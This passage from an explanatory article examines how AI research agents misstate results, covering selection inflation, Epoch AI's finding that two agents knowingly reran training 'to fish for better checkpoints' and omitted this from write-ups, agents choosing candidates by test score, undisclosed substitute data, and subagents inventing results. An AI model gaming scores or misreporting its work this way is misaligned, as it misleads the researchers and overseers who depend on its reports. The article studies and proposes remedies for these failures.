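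Some verdicts look wrong. Astra faulted one paper by Fable 5 for missing tests on other metals, but a separate check of the files contradicted this. A paper by Opus 5 failed because prediction files were missing, but the records show Opus 5 loading and analysing those files, so they may have been lost when the researchers collected the results. In a third case, the reference data promised in the task description were not in the agent's workspace, and the agent was not allowed to generate new data. These problems mainly affect completeness and sufficiency. They make the total of zero fully successful papers weaker evidence against the agents than it seems, but they do little to explain the 85 papers whose numbers contradict the record.

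### Accurate numbers and an unsupported conclusion

A smaller study with closer reading, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), reached a partly different result. In its "shadow evaluations", an agent received the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and that paper's authors graded the answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the question.

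They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the tables a model was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 worth of model use, and graphics processors for experiments. The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled for weaker ones.

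Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its paper more convincing. Both agents started with attractive claims, then dropped them and reported negative results. They also supplied code to reproduce every result. Five times, a subagent (a second copy of the model working on part of the task) invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught it each time.

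That is hard to reconcile with the table above, where none of the same model's 15 papers met the integrity condition. The results differ partly because any disagreement between paper and code could fail a paper in the larger test, while Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception that made the conclusion more marketable. They had also instructed the main agent to double-check its subagents. And with only two papers, both could be better than usual.

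One of the papers contained a serious overclaim even without false numbers. The agent tried several ways to detect changed data from the model's internal workings, and when all of them failed, it concluded that no such signals could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general statement by example. Rerunning the agent's code would reproduce the failed attempts but wouldn't reveal the error, so someone has to read the argument to catch it.

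A subagent that saw only the finished paper reviewed the agents' drafts across fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. The agents could also consult three outside AI reviewers. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink were much less favourable. Both agents gave the Stanford verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. This resembles selective reporting of experiments, and a screener who receives a favourable AI review with a paper should ask how many other reviews there were.

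When the reviews found fundamental problems, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. David Africa, an author of the persona study, described the resulting paper as so "dense and heavily hedged" that it obscured what the agent had done. Readers often take caveats as a sign of care, but here they partly replaced better experiments.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Neither seems likely to make a grader give a good paper 1 out of 6, but either could affect how the team explains the failures.

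### Where misstatements enter

Misstatements often start when code fails to run. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. After a failed run, the agent often wrote plausible results to replace the missing ones. The experiments covered ten tasks and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations old, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. It also counts invented and invalid results together, so it cannot show how far outright invention has declined.

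An agent may quietly change the experiment rather than invent a result. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine learning project from idea to paper with very little human help. Three failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a particular planning method. Training hit a time limit after 1% of the steps, and the agent rewrote the script with a simpler, standard algorithm that it described as more efficient. The new code could run, but it no longer tested the original idea. If a paper still describes the original plan after such a change, it will not match the code.

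The agents also continued experiments even when the results could not be informative. In one case they went ahead with a comparison even though the baseline was performing 95% below its published level, so beating it would have shown nothing. When they wrote up the work, they called it the first of its kind regardless of what the experiments had found.

The fourth project produced a paper on detecting attempts to make chatbots break their rules. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted it, along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. But people helped at important points. The evaluation agent missed degenerate output until a human stepped in, and Trehan and Chopra edited the text with the coding agent to tone down optimistic claims. Readers may therefore learn little from a polished, properly hedged paper about what the agent would have claimed alone.

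Research agents are also less reliable when they combine separate results into an overall interpretation. Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, analyses data and searches the literature in parallel for hours, then writes a report that cites code or a publication for every statement. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues had independent scientists check 102 statements from three reports, and the scientists found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation.

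These percentages imply that only 19 of the statements were interpretations, 11 of them accurate, so the last figure is rough. If it is close to right, it is a problem for hurried readers, because a paper's abstract and conclusion consist largely of interpretations, and a claimed breakthrough is usually one too. A screener who checks a few easy numbers in the results section could end up trusting the headline claim more than it deserves.

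### Competing explanations

One common explanation for these misstatements is that training rewards pleasing answers. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their responses, and people tend to like agreeable, confident ones. Trehan and Chopra believe that this makes agents describe bad results positively, but they did not test it.

*PseudoBench* (2026) shows how readily research agents can comply with requests to support pseudoscience. Its developers collected 200 claims, including designs for perpetual motion machines, and asked seven agents to carry out a research project in support of each. The agents hardly ever refused. They typically delivered a complete paper, with a method, analysis and references, in 3.5 to 14 minutes. The papers kept closer to the original claim when it sounded like ordinary physics, engineering or earth science than when it was about mathematics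 or mystical energy.

To measure "resistance", the benchmark has a model score each paper for quality, faithfulness to the false claim and persuasiveness, then subtracts the average of the three scores from 100. The headline figure, a best resistance of 27.4%, is therefore not a refusal rate. Even a perfectly written debunking would get only about 67, because good writing lowers the score. The low scores still mean that agents mostly produced presentable papers in favour of the false claims.

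Arguing a false claim on request is different from misreporting one's own experiments, so *PseudoBench* supports the explanation only indirectly. The shadow evaluations count against a simple version of it. Before those runs, seven of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to cherry-pick results or otherwise make them look better than they were, but the agents instead gave up attractive claims. Developers widely use some form of training on human preferences, so its presence alone also cannot explain why Astra passed on 11 papers and Opus 5 on none. Differences in how each company does this training might explain the gap, but none of these studies compared versions of a model that differed only in that training.

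Weak self-checking has more direct evidence, since Lee and colleagues found it in 58 of the 64 records they read. But because it is so common, it does little to explain why some papers pass and others fail. According to the notes on individual cases, it often did not account for the failed grade. Better detection may not be enough, either. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents failed to act on them.

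Researchers have partly tested two mundane explanations, poor software around the model and too little effort. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-table project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its developer's own software, and saw most of the same failures. Their earlier trial runs with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off had produced worse writing and thinner literature reviews, so reasoning helped but did not remove the underlying problems. Lee and colleagues found that when the same agent spent longer on one problem than on another, its paper was no more likely to meet the conditions. This is only a correlation, and harder problems may take longer, but simply giving current agents more time looks unpromising.

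The remaining explanation is that agents write from summaries of summaries. Trehan and Chopra traced false reports of success to an evaluation agent that had read report files from the experiment stage instead of the raw logs. If an agent describes a failed run as promising in the first file, every later document can repeat the error, and the agent that writes the paper may never see the failure. This explanation would fit both the low accuracy of Kosmos's interpretations and the success of the main agents that were told to double-check their subagents.

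We find this the most plausible of the explanations for claims of success after a failed run, but it rests on observations from a few projects. None of these studies ran the same agent with and without access to the raw logs. That experiment would be fairly easy to run. One agent would complete a set of projects and write each paper twice, once from the logs and once from its own summaries, and researchers would count the misstatements in both versions.

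## How choosing the best of many attempts inflates a result

A research agent can copy a number correctly from its logs and still mislead readers if the logs hold a hundred runs and the paper shows only the best one. Training a machine learning model twice with the same code usually gives slightly different scores, because the starting values and the order of the data are set randomly, based on a number called the seed. In the laboratory, two batches of the same catalyst rarely give exactly the same yield. An agent that repeats an experiment and keeps the highest score is partly selecting for luck, and the expected inflation can be calculated with simple mathematics.

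### The expected best of many runs

Suppose a new training method has no effect, and its scores follow a bell curve centered on the baseline's average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. About two-thirds of runs then score within half a point of that average. A single run has a 50% chance of scoring above the average, but the better of two runs has a 75% chance.

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) works out the general case. If one run has probability F(x) of scoring at most x, the best of n independent runs has probability F(x)^n of doing so, because all n runs must score at most x. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best is the average plus the standard deviation times a constant that depends only on n. The constant is about 1.5 for 10 runs and 2.5 for 100, so the useless method appears to gain about 1.25 points when its developer reports the best of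 100 runs.

| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Apparent gain of a useless method, in points | Chance that at least one attempt is significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | Over 99.9% |

The bell-curve assumption affects the size of the inflation but not its direction. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the expected best of two or more independent runs exceeds the average for any distribution with a finite average and some variation. If F(x) is the probability that a single run scores at most x, then F(x)^n is the probability that all n runs do. F(x)^n is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the best of several runs is more likely than a single run to exceed x.

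The inflation grows slowly once n is large. Going from 100 runs to 1,000 adds less than 0.4 points in this example, so a screener can usefully estimate the inflation even if they only know the number of attempts to within a factor of ten. A claimed gain of 0.8 points could easily be luck from picking the best of ten runs. A gain of 5 points is ten standard deviations, which is too large to explain by any feasible number of reruns, so the screener should look for a different kind of error.

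If an agent runs its own method 100 times, comparing the best score with a single run of the baseline, or with a figure copied from an older paper, favors the agent's method. If the baseline also gets 100 runs and its scores vary as much, both best scores rise by the same amount and the comparison stays fair.

People also find good catalysts and training methods by choosing the best of many attempts, so it would be wrong to dismiss every winner's gain as noise. Suppose 100 methods have true gains that vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and each is measured once with noise of standard deviation σ. If the true gains and the noise both follow bell curves, the real fraction of the winner's apparent gain is, on average, τ² / (τ² + σ²). When τ and σ are both 0.5 points, the winner appears to gain 1.8 points and really gains about 0.9. When τ is only 0.1 and σ is still 0.5, it appears to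 gain 1.3 points and really gains about 0.05. The two results would look similar when announced, but a few new runs of the winning method would distinguish them.

### Ten teams and one reported success

The same problem arises when the attempts belong to different people. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, considered n teams that independently test the same hypothesis, and asked how likely it is to be true if at least one team reports a statistically significant effect:

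positive predictive value = R(1 − β^n) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those researchers test, so R = 0.1 means one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, a base rate of about 9%. The false alarm rate α is the probability that a study finds an effect where none exists. The miss rate β is the probability that it misses a real one, so the study's statistical power is 1 − β. The formula assumes that all n studies have the same power and that nobody distorts the results.

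This is the positive predictive value formula given at the start, with new values for the sensitivity and the false positive rate. All n teams miss a true hypothesis with probability β^n, so the sensitivity becomes 1 − β^n. At least one team reports a success for a false hypothesis with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n, which is the new false positive rate.

When a field tests one true hypothesis for every ten false ones (R = 0.1), with α = 0.05 and a power of 0.8, a single team's positive finding is true about 62% of the time. If several teams test the same hypothesis and at least one gets a positive result, the hypothesis is true 31% of the time with five teams and 20% with ten. Going from one team to ten raises the chance of detecting a true hypothesis from 80% to nearly 100%, but it also raises the chance that a false hypothesis gets at least one positive result from 5% to 40%.

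The effect is worse when true hypotheses are rarer. Ioannidis gives the example of searching 100,000 gene variants, of which ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. A barely significant result from one team with 60% power has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being real. If ten teams search and at least one gets such a result, he puts the chance at 1.5 in 10,000, although his formula with the same inputs gives about 2.5. Either figure is close to the 1 in 10,000 chance before any research.

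These low values apply when a reader hears about one success and knows nothing about the other nine studies. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to cover several successes. With R = 0.1 and a power of 0.8, a hypothesis with at least three positive results out of ten is true 90% of the time. By the same reasoning, if a reader learns that exactly one of the ten studies succeeded, the probability drops to about one in a million, because a real effect would normally have produced around eight successes. Selective reporting therefore removes much of the evidence by leaving out the failures.

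Ioannidis also models distortion, using u for the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. In the example, a u of 0.3 lowers a single team's figure from 62% to 20%, as much as adding nine teams would.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but call the argument partly circular because no study in the model can provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that α can take any value, so the equations can accommodate stronger evidence. For example, if ten teams each require a result that chance would produce only 0.1% of the time, and their studies are large enough to keep 80% power, the figure rises from 20% to about 91%.

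*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines another objection, which is that dividing hypotheses into true and false overlooks the many effects that are real but tiny. This objection seems especially apt for machine learning, where almost any change to a training method moves the score a little. The formula with τ and σ is usually the better guide there. Ioannidis's formula suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a material is a superconductor.

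### When parallel agents count as separate teams

A hundred agents working on one problem resemble a hundred independent teams if chance affects each one separately, for example because each uses its own random seeds and collects its own data. Reporting only the best result then inflates it by the amount shown in the table.

When copies of one model propose similar ideas and score them on the same test set, their attempts are less independent. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) describes this using effective multiplicity, the number of really different attempts. A thousand trading strategies that fall into ten groups of near-duplicates inflate the best result about as much as ten strategies would. The mathematics holds only in a limiting case, so the paper relies on simulations for support.

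If the errors of any two of the 100 runs have a correlation of 0.9, selecting the best run adds about 0.4 points, compared with 1.25 if the runs were independent. But the correlated runs share most of their error. If mislabelled test examples happen to favour the method, they raise all 100 scores together, and more runs will not expose the problem. A reader may also mistake the agreement between runs for 100 replications, although it is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

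Parallel agents have one advantage over separate teams. Their operator can keep a complete record and report how many agents tried, whereas ten laboratories may never learn of each other's failures.

### Reruns in Epoch AI's study

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, published evidence that capable agents knowingly select lucky runs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer report of the same name (Owen, 2026) on a test called InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. In this first test, the technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

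GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain that SDPO provides, but its method made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did.

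Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs after struggling to make progress. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

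*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, and that little of the claimed improvement remained without that selection. Choosing separately for each dataset inflates the result more than choosing one run overall. For instance, if a benchmark averages four datasets, each with independent noise of 0.5 points, the best single run out of 100 will look about 0.6 points better than it is. Averaging the best score on each dataset instead inflates the result by about 1.25 points. Those four scores may also come from different runs, in which case no single trained model achieved all of them.

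Sol's fall from 35% to 15% reflects both selection and the correction for slower training. Epoch's study covers only one task, so it provides little evidence about how often agents select seeds, but seed selection has also appeared in work by Anthropic's automated alignment researchers.

By contrast, agents in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues dropped attractive claims when the tests went badly. One plausible reason is that Epoch's agents had a numerical score to beat, which reruns can raise, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had an open question and no single score to improve.

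Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of SDPO but did not mention the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Noise can also lead an agent to discard a working method after a few unlucky runs.

### Selection inside the agent's software

Fable 5 and Sol chose to rerun their experiments, but an agent can also select lucky results because of how its developers built it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. They invented a task so that neither agent's language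 model could have memorised the answers. Each agent had to develop a program that reads sequences of coloured shapes and predicts whether each sequence obeys a hidden rule.

For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled their order and asked each agent to pick four. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of its selections, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 did respond to difficulty, making 47.1% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best existing score on each dataset and 18.0% when it could not.

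To detect leaks, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the agent had used the test answers. Neither agent used them, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a sample or with data it had made up. It did not always disclose this in the resulting papers.

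The metric test gave the agents two equally valid measures of accuracy and added noise that made results look worse on one of them. Neither agent systematically preferred the measure with the better results. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure whenever the instructions listed it first, and The AI Scientist v2 often used its own measures instead.

The last test examines selection most directly. Both agents have an internal scoring step that compares candidate experiments and picks one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidates that ranked in the same order on training data, validation data (which developers use to choose between versions) and test data. They then reversed only the test scores. A sound procedure ignores test scores at this stage, so the choices should have stayed the same.

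The share of trials in which Agent Laboratory chose the top candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. For The AI Scientist v2, it fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and the system chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49.0% of trials, up from zero. The 200 trials per condition came from 20 projects repeated ten times, so they provide less information than 200 separate projects would, but that can't easily explain a rise from zero to almost half.

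If five candidates differ only by chance, choosing the one with the best test score adds 1.16 standard deviations to the reported result on average. An agent that does this at several stages adds more, even if every statement in its paper is true.

These were 2025 systems, and their developers did not dispute the findings. In NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, says the core findings are worth taking seriously and notes that such tools carry disclaimers about human oversight. Disclaimers are little help to a reviewer who receives only the finished paper, so Luo and colleagues also measured how much it helps a reviewer to see the logs and code. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find it, first from the paper alone and then with the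 logs and code added.

| Fault | Faulty projects caught: paper alone | Faulty projects caught: with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged: paper alone | Sound projects wrongly flagged: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

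Overall accuracy rose from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 74%. For selection by test score, a project that passed the check had a 52% chance of being sound when the reviewer saw only the paper, and 69% when it saw everything. The 69% figure improves on the 50% starting point but is far too low to certify a breakthrough. Real audits may be harder, because the researchers planted some of the faults themselves and told the model which fault to look for. A stronger model would probably do better.

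### Remedies

Keeping a record of every run makes the other remedies possible. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, has published an agent project in which one file lists every completed run with its settings, chosen checkpoint and scores. A reader can count the attempts from such a file, but it can omit runs that crashed or that the agent stopped early because they looked unpromising. The software that launches experiments should therefore log each run before it begins. Checking the paper's numbers against the files will not reveal selection, because the best run's score will match.

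Authors who keep a full record of their trials can report more than the best score. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. Readers can then compare two methods at the same number of trials and see whether one wins only because its developers tried more settings.

Fixing the analysis in advance limits the choices an agent can make after seeing the results. The plan has to name the metric, the datasets, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. An agent can write such a plan in seconds, even after seeing the data, so the plan's date is weak evidence unless someone else controls access to the data. Prime Intellect, an AI company that had agents compete to train a model in the fewest steps, decided in advance that a record would count only if the average loss (a measure of error) over runs passed a significance test.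 This rule stops an agent from claiming a record with one lucky run, but the agent can still try many configurations. If it averages four runs for each of 100 useless configurations, the best average will look about 0.6 points too good in the earlier example, which is half the inflation from single runs but takes four times as much computing.

The usual correction for multiple attempts, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of attempts, n. In Ioannidis's example, ten teams would each use a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, and the probability that a reported success is true would rise from 20% back to about 67%. Each study's power would fall from 80% to about 50% unless it collected more data. The correction is too strict when attempts are near-duplicates and too lenient when the agent has left some out of the count. We would rather see a rough estimate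 of n than none, since the inflation depends only weakly on n.

Testing once on held-out data removes the selection bias, even if n is unknown. If the agent chooses its winner on validation data and then scores it on data that played no part in the choice, the new score is as likely to be unlucky as lucky. One score is still noisy, so the single evaluation should include several fresh runs, and the plan should fix their number in advance. The agent must also have no access to the test data before that evaluation. The two systems that Luo and colleagues studied would have failed this requirement.

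Developers can build some of these steps into the agent. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Epoch AI, describes an agent that states in advance what a task requires, tries to refute its own candidates and replays them independently before it accepts a discovery. The agent beat its strongest rival on AlgoTune, a benchmark for making programs faster, but that score measures the quality of the programs, so it can't show how many false discoveries the safeguards prevent. A replay helps against luck only if it uses new seeds or new data, because the same code run with the old seed will often reproduce the same lucky result.

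Even if each project uses its held-out test only once, choosing between projects by their test scores can inflate the reported result. Suppose 100 agents each finish a project, use a separate held-out test once, and follow every rule. If their operator announces only the project with the highest test score, that score is still the best of 100. To prevent this, the operator must either publish all 100 results or test the winner again on data that none of the agents has used.

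## Tracing reported numbers to logs and rerunning the code

Suppose a research agent's paper on a quantum system reports an entropy of 0.8749 bits. A screener who has the agent's files can look for the logged result behind that number, or rerun the code to see whether it gives the same number. Either check can confirm the number, contradict it or leave it unresolved. Many alarming statistics about AI research come from counting unresolved numbers as contradicted.

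### Following one number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to trace the numbers in papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which 21 of 135 agent-written papers met the integrity condition. The program first extracts the claims by reading a paper's source text and keeping every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, it keeps the row label, column header and caption instead.

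The program skips whole numbers because most are counts, years or settings. This keeps the list short, but it means the program misses some typical errors. For example, one agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 epochs (passes through the data) when its logs recorded 320, and another reported ten seeds after running nine.

A paper's overall score also depends on how the checker divides the paper into claims. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent reproduced four papers over twelve runs, and repeated runs split the same paper into different sets of claims. Two checkers could therefore agree about every number and still report different percentages for the paper.

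The next step is to search the agent's files for each value, allowing for rounding. Only machine-written results, such as data tables and logs, count as evidence, because a number the agent typed into its notes may not have come from an experiment. This rule is easy to break by accident. While testing their program, Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed that it was searching a copy of the paper itself, so it could find a reported number there and treat it as evidence.

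The entropy value matched two entries, one of them a result of 0.87487 labelled as half-chain entropy in bits, and the program accepted it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, not the result the paper's sentence described.

Tracing a number to a log doesn't show that the described code produced it. Checking that means running the code, which requires the code itself, the data, any outside models and enough computing power. Whoever reruns it must also decide how close the new number has to be to the original. If single runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two runs of the same code has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and about one rerun in six will differ from a correctly reported original by more than a point. A mismatch of that size is therefore weak evidence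 against the paper.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

To find out what kinds of errors the papers contained, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes. They traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 were not in the files. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

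Some papers gave a standard deviation as a mean, or the baseline's score as the new method's. Others reported a single seed's result as an average over seeds. In one case, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The six missing numbers may not be fabrications, since some came from earlier literature and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

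Both labellers were on the research team, though they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both examined. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier answers, five labels changed, all towards misattribution. The true share of misattributed numbers may therefore be somewhat higher.

Searching the files for a reported value catches few wrong numbers, because most of them are real results from somewhere else. The search accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the development papers and 87% in the held-out test papers. Large result files also contain so many values that almost any number will match something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched for numbers they had deliberately made wrong, 88% matched.

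### Context and decoys

The program therefore also compares the words around the number with the labels on each matching entry:

score = shared words / √(words in either × words in the claim's context)

If the claim's context has 12 distinct words, the entry's label and file path have 5, and 4 words appear in both, the two sets contain 13 distinct words together and the score is 4 / √(13 × 12), or about 0.32. If only one word appeared in both, the score would be about 0.07, which is below the program's minimum of 0.12.

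A wrong number can still reach that score by chance, particularly in a file full of similar values with similar labels. To guard against this, the program generates ten decoys close to the reported number. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, skipping 0.4583 itself. The program scores each decoy as if it had appeared in the same sentence, and certifies the reported number only if it scores higher than all ten.

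Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested these parts separately. The context score provided most of the protection against misattribution, raising the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys did not improve that share, and it reduced the proportion of traceable numbers that the program certified from 60% to 49%. But the decoys did help against invented values. On a separate set of deliberately wrong numbers, they cut the share that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. A screener concerned only with misattribution could reasonably leave the decoys out.

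Replacing the word comparison with a language model's measure of similar meaning reduced the number of values the program certified from 57 to 21 at the same precision. File labels are often abbreviations, and the labels for a mean and a standard deviation may differ only by a short suffix.

### What certification settles

The full program certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. In the papers set aside for testing, 27 of the 29 numbers it certified were traceable. But it certified only about 23% of the numbers in those papers, after adjusting for the sampling.

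About 57% of the uncertified numbers in those papers were traceable anyway, so a reader who took a missing certificate as proof of error would be wrong more often than right. By our calculation from the published rates, about two-thirds of all the numbers were traceable. Certification raises the probability that a number is traceable to about 95%, while a lack of certification lowers it by only about ten percentage points.

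In a sample of 37 traceable numbers that the program missed, a different entry scored higher than the right one in 18 cases. In 13, the right entry scored just below the threshold, often because one sentence contained several numbers. In the other 6, a decoy matched as well as the right entry.

A language model makes different mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and candidate entries that the human labellers had seen. The table compares the methods on 129 numbers that were not used to tune them, 94 of which were traceable.

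| Method | Numbers accepted | Accepted numbers that were traceable | Share of traceable numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 127 | 74% | 100% |
| Program with context and decoys | 57 | 89% | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 89% | 97% |
| Both the program and the language model | 52 | 98% | 54% |

Across the full labelled sample, the language model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers and the program accepted 7, although the language model looks clearly better in this table. All 19 were misattributed. It is probably most useful to accept a number when both methods agree, and to have the language model sort the rest for a person to examine.

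### Differences between agents and between judges

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the program on the whole benchmark, and it produced results for 99 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The team attributes the gap to differences in how traceable the numbers are, because the program had certified about half of the numbers labelled traceable, both for Sol and for the other agents.

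We doubt this explains the whole gap. The researchers deliberately took about 40% of the labelled numbers in each paper from those already certified, which makes the two figures closer. A program that typically finds a third of traceable numbers could hardly certify 63% of Sol's unless it worked much better on Sol's files. Clearer file labels probably account for part of the difference. The figure for Astra also comes from only four papers.

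The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of the model's numbers. Only two or three questions per paper concern whether numbers are traceable, so the judge mostly checks headline results. Opus 5.5 may report those correctly and the rest less carefully, but confirming this would take more hand labelling.

That judge was Astra, which had also written some of the papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers with the same questions. Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, whereas Astra had passed 6. Each model gave nearly the same answers when it graded a paper again, so rerunning either model alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

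Opus 5.5 failed OpenAI's agents on 1.3% of the integrity questions, compared with Astra's 3.5%, which makes it less likely that Astra's good results came from favouring its own work. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last, so that order is more trustworthy than any particular pass rate.

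### Running the code

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent extracts the numerical results and figures from a paper and looks for contradictions in the code and saved results. The agent runs the experiments when it cannot settle a claim by reading alone.

Each claim gets one of six verdicts. A claim is "verified" if the code or a rerun supports it. "Data fabrication" means the code used different data from what the paper describes, "experiment fabrication" means the code carried out a different procedure, and "result fabrication" means the number doesn't match the logs or the rerun. "No code files" and "insufficient evidence" leave the claim undecided. If several kinds of fabrication apply, the system picks the first in the order data, experiment, result.

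FabScore counts formula bugs and real numbers taken from the wrong run as "fabrication", so "contradiction" is a better word for what it measures. Of 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers, it verified 50.0%, contradicted 21.2% and left 28.8% undecided. The closest thing to invented results was code that replaced part of an experiment with typed-in or simulated values, which affected about 7.5% of all claims by our calculation.

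| Source of the papers | Claims verified | Claims undecided | Claims contradicted | Papers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 83% | 4% | 14% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 42% | 7% | 51% | 50% |
| Agents4Science conference, accepted (2025) | 20% | 69% | 12% | 59% |
| Agents4Science conference, rejected (2025) | 30% | 17% | 54% | 82% |
| FARS (2026) | 98% | 2% | 0.4% | 10% |

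Agents4Science is a conference for papers whose main author is an AI system. The other sources are research agents. FARS, the newest, did far better than the rest, so the overall rate of 21.2% is a poor estimate of the rate for a current system.

FabScore marked 12% of the claims in accepted conference papers as contradicted, compared with 54% in rejected ones, but it left more than two-thirds of the claims in the accepted papers undecided. The gap is narrower among the claims it could settle, where it marked about 37% as contradicted in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. Authors could lower the contradicted share of all claims simply by releasing less code.

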